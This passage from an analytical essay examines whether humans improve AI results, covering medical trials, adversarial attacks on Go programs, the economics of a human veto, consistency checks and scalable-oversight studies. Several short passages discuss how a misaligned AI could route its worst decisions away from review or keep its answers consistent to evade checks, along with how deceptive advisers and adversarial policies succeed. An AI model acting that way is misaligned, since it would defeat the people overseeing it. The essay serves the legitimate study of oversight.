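The physicians made 736 decisions in all, of which 521 were correct before they saw the AI's answer. In 171 cases the AI was right and the physician was initially wrong, and in 48 it was the other way round. The AI therefore answered 521 + 171 − 48 = 644 questions correctly, or 87.5%. The physicians saved 31 of the 48 answers that the AI would have got wrong. But they rejected correct advice 61 times, and in six other cases they abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it. The team's total was

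644 + 31 − 61 − 6 = 608

or 82.6%, about five points below the AI. A physician who always knew which answer to believe would have reached 521 + 171 = 692, or 94%. The physicians' knowledge could therefore still have improved this AI's results, but they could not tell reliably enough when to use it.

The sources meant to help physicians decide had mixed effects. When physicians thought a source supported the AI's answer, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But apparent support also made them worse at resisting wrong advice. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The size of the effect is uncertain because these numbers are small and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally. The physicians lacked skill in judging when to trust the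 AI, and a persuasive but irrelevant citation can make that judgment harder.

That skill can add less when the model is better. The AI in this study used Llama 4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The same system answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly when it used GPT-5. A physician working with that version would have fewer errors to catch, but wrongly rejecting an answer would do as much harm as before.

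| Experiment | People alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Fake reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used evidence of this kind in a *JAMA* essay of August 2026 to argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working with AI, at least for some tasks, and that a human who checks the AI is likely to make its results worse. They cited people's tendency to distrust algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and the loss of skill that comes from relying on them. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay makes an exception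 for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and that two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care. Nearly all the evidence also comes from written or simulated cases, where a physician has no patient to examine.

Other results suggest that the problem lies partly in giving one person the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes. Someone who is usually less accurate than an AI can still improve a group's answer if their errors differ from the AI's and they cannot overrule a better answer alone. This is an exception to the pattern, but the human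 in such a group has only a vote, whereas the human in a centaur team makes the final choice.

Practice might improve the results too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that experiments should give people a chance to learn how to work with the AI and then test whether they have. The clinicians in the trials had at most a few cases to learn from. Cowen reported that some of the best freestyle players picked up their skills within about twenty hours. That is far longer than any of these physicians spent with the AI during a trial, so the trials don't show what a physician with that much practice could add.

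### Go and its blind spot

Gwern claims that human–AI teams in Go were useful for a year at best, starting from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo lost its one game after badly misjudging a position, so a top professional might have been able to spot such "delusions" and correct them. Gwern thought a human partner would only have hindered Master, the stronger version that played the world's top player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Gwern infers this from the gap in strength and cites no match between Master alone and Master with a human partner.

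A superhuman Go program can still have weaknesses that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was poor at ordinary Go. Its main strategy was to induce KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Strong human players learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

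In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: further training on the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Although KataGo was far stronger than any person, a human partner who knew the trick could have improved its play by intervening in time. In Arbital's terms, KataGo was superhuman but not efficient. The same partner would have had almost nothing to do in ordinary games, where opponents do not set the trap. Gwern's estimate of a year may therefore be about right for normal play but too short for play against someone searching for weaknesses, who can choose the positions in which the machine is at its worst.

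### Software and research in 2026

Software work has no fixed list of moves, and much of it is deciding what to build. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was finding out what customers need, planning, testing, and understanding the code well enough to answer for it, and he expects these parts to grow as coding gets cheaper. He also reports that over about two years AI agents became much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable, where reliability includes succeeding consistently at the same task.

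This repeats the arithmetic example, in which people kept their jobs until machines could both do the sums and organise the work. Narayanan's division of the job explains why engineers are still needed now, but not why AI could not take over planning and testing later. His stronger reason is that people can decide not to hand over control, but this concerns what society should allow rather than who does the work better.

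In the same talk, Narayanan compares knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He says AI has not replaced software engineers so far. He and his colleagues looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure. Translation is a more extreme example because, by his account, AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of people employed as translators has stayed roughly stable.

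Employment does not measure how much people improve the results. A company may keep an engineer because the AI would otherwise get the code wrong, or because its rules require someone to approve each change. A correspondence chess final similarly needs human entrants whether or not they improve the moves.

Narayanan's group is running an experiment that comes closer to a proper test of Gwern's argument. The group gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem on which researchers have done unpublished work, and those researchers then judge the agents' work. This allows a comparison between people and AI working separately, but a proper test would also need researchers working with the agents on the same problems.

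## What this means for augmentation and human oversight

A person who works with an AI system can do three jobs. A contributor improves the result, a checker stops wrong results, and an authority decides what the result is for. In a centaur team, the human contributes mostly by checking the engine's moves and has almost nothing to decide as an authority, because both partners want to win and the rules determine who has won. The evidence from chess is therefore mainly about whether people can contribute.

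Human oversight, meaning people's ability to check, stop or correct what an AI system does, depends on the other two jobs. It exists for cases where the system may have the wrong aim, or where its output may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. In a small chess example of the authority's job, freestyle engines took risks to win when a draw was enough to qualify, and a beginner who had read the tournament rules could have corrected them. A comment on *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 LessWrong post based mostly on researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, makes the same point about AI in general. It says that people who tell a well-behaved AI what they want remain valuable even after they have stopped improving its work.

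*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the amount of oversight a process needs minus the amount it gets. When people stop contributing to a process, they may understand it less, which makes it harder to oversee, but the process doesn't need any less oversight.

### The argument from competition

Gwern argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition will also push people out of the job of checking an AI's work. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool" would calculate and display the best action, and a person would decide whether to carry it out, whereas an "agent" carries out the action itself.

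Gwern's first argument is about speed. Amdahl's law gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the human's share of the original time and s is how many times faster the machine's part becomes. If a human accounts for half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the machine gets. The faster the machine becomes, the more speed is gained by removing the human. Suppose the human and the machine each take one second. Removing the human then doubles the speed. If the machine later becomes 100 times faster while the human still takes one second, the pair takes 1.01 seconds and the machine alone takes 0.01, so removing the human makes the process 101 times faster.

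Human error can have the same effect. Gwern's example is advanced chess, where, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won from around 2007 because the opposing human made a mistake. That date looks too early, since human–engine teams still had a small lead over engines alone in 2014. Gwern adds that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them, like drivers who follow satellite navigation.

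The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about each problem. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act and do what the tool does. Like the argument that a centaur can always copy the engine, this proof needs a qualification. Gwern notes that the agent must have enough data to learn when it should not act.

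Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

How strongly competition pushes firms to remove human overseers depends on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. A firm that stands to lose its own money has a good reason to pay for a person who can shut the system down, even if that person is slow. If the losses would fall on other people, the first firm to remove the human gains an advantage, and preventing that removal would take a law or an agreement among rivals.

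### What a veto is worth

A human can make most decisions slightly worse and still be worth having. Suppose an AI system makes decisions for a company, and one in 10,000 would cost it $50,000. A reviewer who can veto any decision would stop 60% of these disasters. The reviewer also delays every decision, at a cost of $0.50, and wrongly blocks one good decision in a hundred, at a cost of $50 each time. Reviewing therefore costs 0.50 + 0.01 × 50 = $1 per decision. If p is the chance of a disaster, q the chance that the reviewer stops it, L the loss and c the cost of reviewing, the veto is worth

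p × q × L − c = 0.0001 × 0.6 × 50,000 − 1 = $2

per decision. The numbers are invented, but they show what the value of a veto depends on.

| Change to the example | Value of the veto per decision |
|---|---|
| None | +$2.00 |
| Disasters become five times rarer | −$0.40 |
| Delay costs $3 instead of $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| The reviewer stops only 10% of disasters | −$0.50 |
| The reviewer stops none | −$1.00 |
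| The reviewer sees only the riskiest tenth of decisions, which contains 90% of disasters | +$2.60 |

A short trial would probably miss the benefit. Over 500 decisions, there is a 95% chance that no disaster occurs, and the reviewer would then appear only to lose the company $500. The medical experiments have a similar limitation. They score average performance on a small number of cases, so they are good evidence about contributors but weak evidence about whether a doctor would stop a rare, catastrophic mistake.

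The last row of the table is the best case for oversight in a competitive market, since it keeps most of the protection at a tenth of the cost. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply oversight and proves that, under certain conditions, minimizing it is compatible with safety guarantees. In the example, somebody has to know which decisions are risky. If the AI sorts them, a system with the wrong aims could put its worst decisions among those that nobody reviews.

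The veto loses money on average when the reviewer catches fewer than 20% of disasters. That threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If a disaster would cost $50 million, the reviewer needs to stop only one in 5,000 to break even, so even very poor oversight can be worthwhile. But a reviewer who cannot recognise a disaster at all is a net loss however high the stakes. This problem is hard to notice because the same reviewer may be excellent at spotting ordinary errors.

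### Finding mistakes in a stronger player

A checker doesn't always need to be as good as the system it checks. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in chess engines by finding answers that contradict each other. Forecasts can be checked in the same way. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a checker can tell this without knowing how good Argentina is.

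"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, using four rules that an amateur can verify. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change its rating, as long as castling is impossible. Swapping White's position with Black's should not change the rating either, and neither should playing the only legal move. Playing Leela's own recommended move should make almost no difference, because the rating already assumes best play.

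| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chances at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut its failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they used an algorithm to search for them instead of testing random positions. Stockfish also had failures.

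So people can find errors in an engine they could never beat. Finding errors is a weaker ability than improving the engine's play, since a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong without showing which. A contradiction could still justify a veto, or at least a second look. But the method misses any error the system makes consistently, and a deceptive system could try to keep its answers consistent. Fixing one kind of contradiction also may not fix others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give consistent forecasts for an event and its opposite, serious violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations when they reworded a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

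### Advisers who lie

A chess engine's blunders aren't deliberate. *Deception Chess*, an experiment on LessWrong, introduced deliberately bad advice by giving a weak player three stronger human advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The experiment modeled a future in which people depend on AI advice about how to make AI safe, without knowing which advice is honest.

In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a weakened version of the engine Komodo, which the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player won in about two and a half hours but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The player had judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good ones.

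The details of the result are less encouraging. The most trusted liar planned to give good advice first and betray the player later, but the engine collapsed before the betrayal. On move 21, this adviser invented a danger to talk the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser supported. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie prevented a blunder that might have lost the game. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but the player rejected it as suspicious. The liars therefore did some harm even without winning an argument, because their presence made good advice harder to accept.

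In a second game, the player was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1900, and lost. Short of time, the player followed a liar's advice to capture a rook and left the queen to be taken, even though the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The player later reported having been sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was lying, but recognising the liar was not enough without time to work out a better move.

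Two games are too few to establish how much the gap in skill mattered, and the organiser never ran a third. Both games had a three-hour limit, the second player was confused about chess notation, and the advisers were humans who made their own mistakes.

### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

Research on scalable oversight has studied the same problem on a larger scale, with AI systems as both supervisor and supervised. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's goal as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided.

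*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures how often such supervision works. It treats oversight as a contest between two players and gives each an Elo rating for that contest, which depends on the player's general ability. It also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. With a gap of 400 general Elo points between the weakest and strongest models, nested oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in a game about finding a backdoor in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated war game. All four rates were lower when the supervised system was stronger.

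A reviewer with a 10% success rate would lose money in the veto example, while one with a 52% rate would be well worth having. The comparison is rough because winning a game isn't the same as stopping a bad decision, but the spread in success rates suggests that the form of oversight can matter as much as the gap. *The Oversight Game* also reports that, in earlier research on mathematical problems, feedback on each step of a model's reasoning worked much better than feedback on the final answer alone. A checker who cannot judge a whole solution may still judge a single step correctly.

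This helps only if someone does the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that an organisation may have the staff and tools for oversight and still skip it because of the cost. By Amdahl's law, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster, so the temptation to skip it should grow.

### Augmentation as a temporary advantage

Another response to the decline of the human contributor is to make the human better. Case (2018), in *How To Become A Centaur*, presented the 2005 freestyle tournament as evidence that people and machines are intelligent in different ways and so do best together. Case accepted that AI might catch up where people are ahead, but took hope from the idea that every intelligence has to specialise. Case based this on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method can beat random chance on all possible problems.

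The theorem doesn't support that hope. It covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to find, and it applies to human brains as much as to computers. One machine could be better than people at every problem people care about without violating it. Case also thought that putting a person in the team would ensure that AI served human values, but that works only if the person can direct the AI effectively. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people usually had the final say, yet on average they made the results worse when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

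*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal on LessWrong, is more specific about the steering. It concerns research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It recommends using raw language models, which simply continue a text, instead of training them to act as assistants with goals of their own. The model supplies the ideas, and only the researcher chooses a direction, using a program called Loom to generate many continuations of a passage, discard the ones that go off track and extend the promising ones.

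The proposal describes its own weaknesses and risks. Much of the evidence that it works is anecdotal, and the same tools could speed up research that makes AI more dangerous. It is also hard to make AI more useful without making it more independent, just as a missile becomes more accurate if it can steer itself. The most serious difficulty is that the tools record every choice the human makes, so people will always be tempted to train a machine on those records and let it make the choices instead. Chess programmers did much the same when they removed the engine faults that freestyle players used to correct.

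*Cyborgism* aims to get as much useful work as possible out of the partnership between people and AI before AI agents take over. *Cyborg Periods* develops this idea by dividing each field into a human period, a "cyborg" period in which teams beat both people and AI alone, and an AI period in which human help is negligible or harmful. Even a brief cyborg period could be decisive, because people would have more power than before and a better view of what advanced AI will look like. The periods will come at different times in different fields, so the order matters. For instance, it would be safer if AI sped up alignment research before it sped up research on making AI more capable.

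A commenter on the post suggests that a better test of when the partnership ends is how to divide a fixed budget of $1,000 between human labour and AI, rather than whether the human adds anything. The AI period begins when moving even one dollar to the human makes the result worse. A human who still improves the engine's moves would fail this test if spending the same money on faster hardware improved them more. A later commenter guesses that this was already the case in chess. Under the budget test, the period when human–engine teams are useful is shorter than under Gwern's definition of the ultrahuman stage.

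Chess is a poor guide to how long human–AI teams will outperform AI alone in other fields. Centaurs kept an advantage over engines for at least a decade after the first freestyle tournaments, but Gwern puts the equivalent period in Go at a year at most. A plan that depends on this period therefore needs to produce something that remains useful after it ends, such as a reliable way to check an AI's work. *Cyborg Periods* recommends practising now, in the parts of each field where automation is furthest along.

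### Brain implants and better teaching

Some people hope to keep the partnership from ending by connecting the brain directly to the machine. *Cyborgism* describes a distant version, which it labels extremely speculative, where brain recordings and eye-tracking give a language model a richer signal than typed text. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, another LessWrong post, goes further and describes an implant that at first accounts for 1% or less of a person's consciousness and, after repeated upgrades, for the vast majority.

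A faster connection between brain and machine would prevent misclicks and reduce delay, but it wouldn't improve the person's judgement. If that judgement is worse than the machine's, bad overrides would only arrive sooner. Amdahl's law also limits the combination's speed. If the brain accounts for 1% of the time and cannot be sped up, the combination can never become more than 100 times faster, while a machine without a brain has no such limit. Whether an implant counts as part of the person, so that the person has kept pace, is a question about identity rather than performance. Even if it does count, an overseer would still need to know whether the combined mind's aims came from the brain or the implant. Oversight may not need the extra bandwidth anyway, since the command to stop is very short and the hard part is knowing when to give it.

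Teaching people what the machine has learned could help with that. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. They searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that corresponded to its plans. They kept the patterns that another AI could learn from and that contained something missing from human games, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

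The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. One idea was to attack a knight with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreat the bishop, because the advanced pawn would make a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
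|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, and their combined correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Some of the teaching failed. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson on one idea but missed the move in a later puzzle on the same idea, and players often mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another.

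The grandmasters can use AlphaZero's ideas against other people, but a player who finds its move less than half the time would add little to a human–engine team. The lessons might be more useful to someone checking AlphaZero's moves, who has to recognise a good reason for a strange move, but the study measured only whether players could find the moves themselves. A closer test of oversight would mix bad moves in with AlphaZero's recommendations and count how many of the bad ones the grandmasters rejected before and after the lessons.
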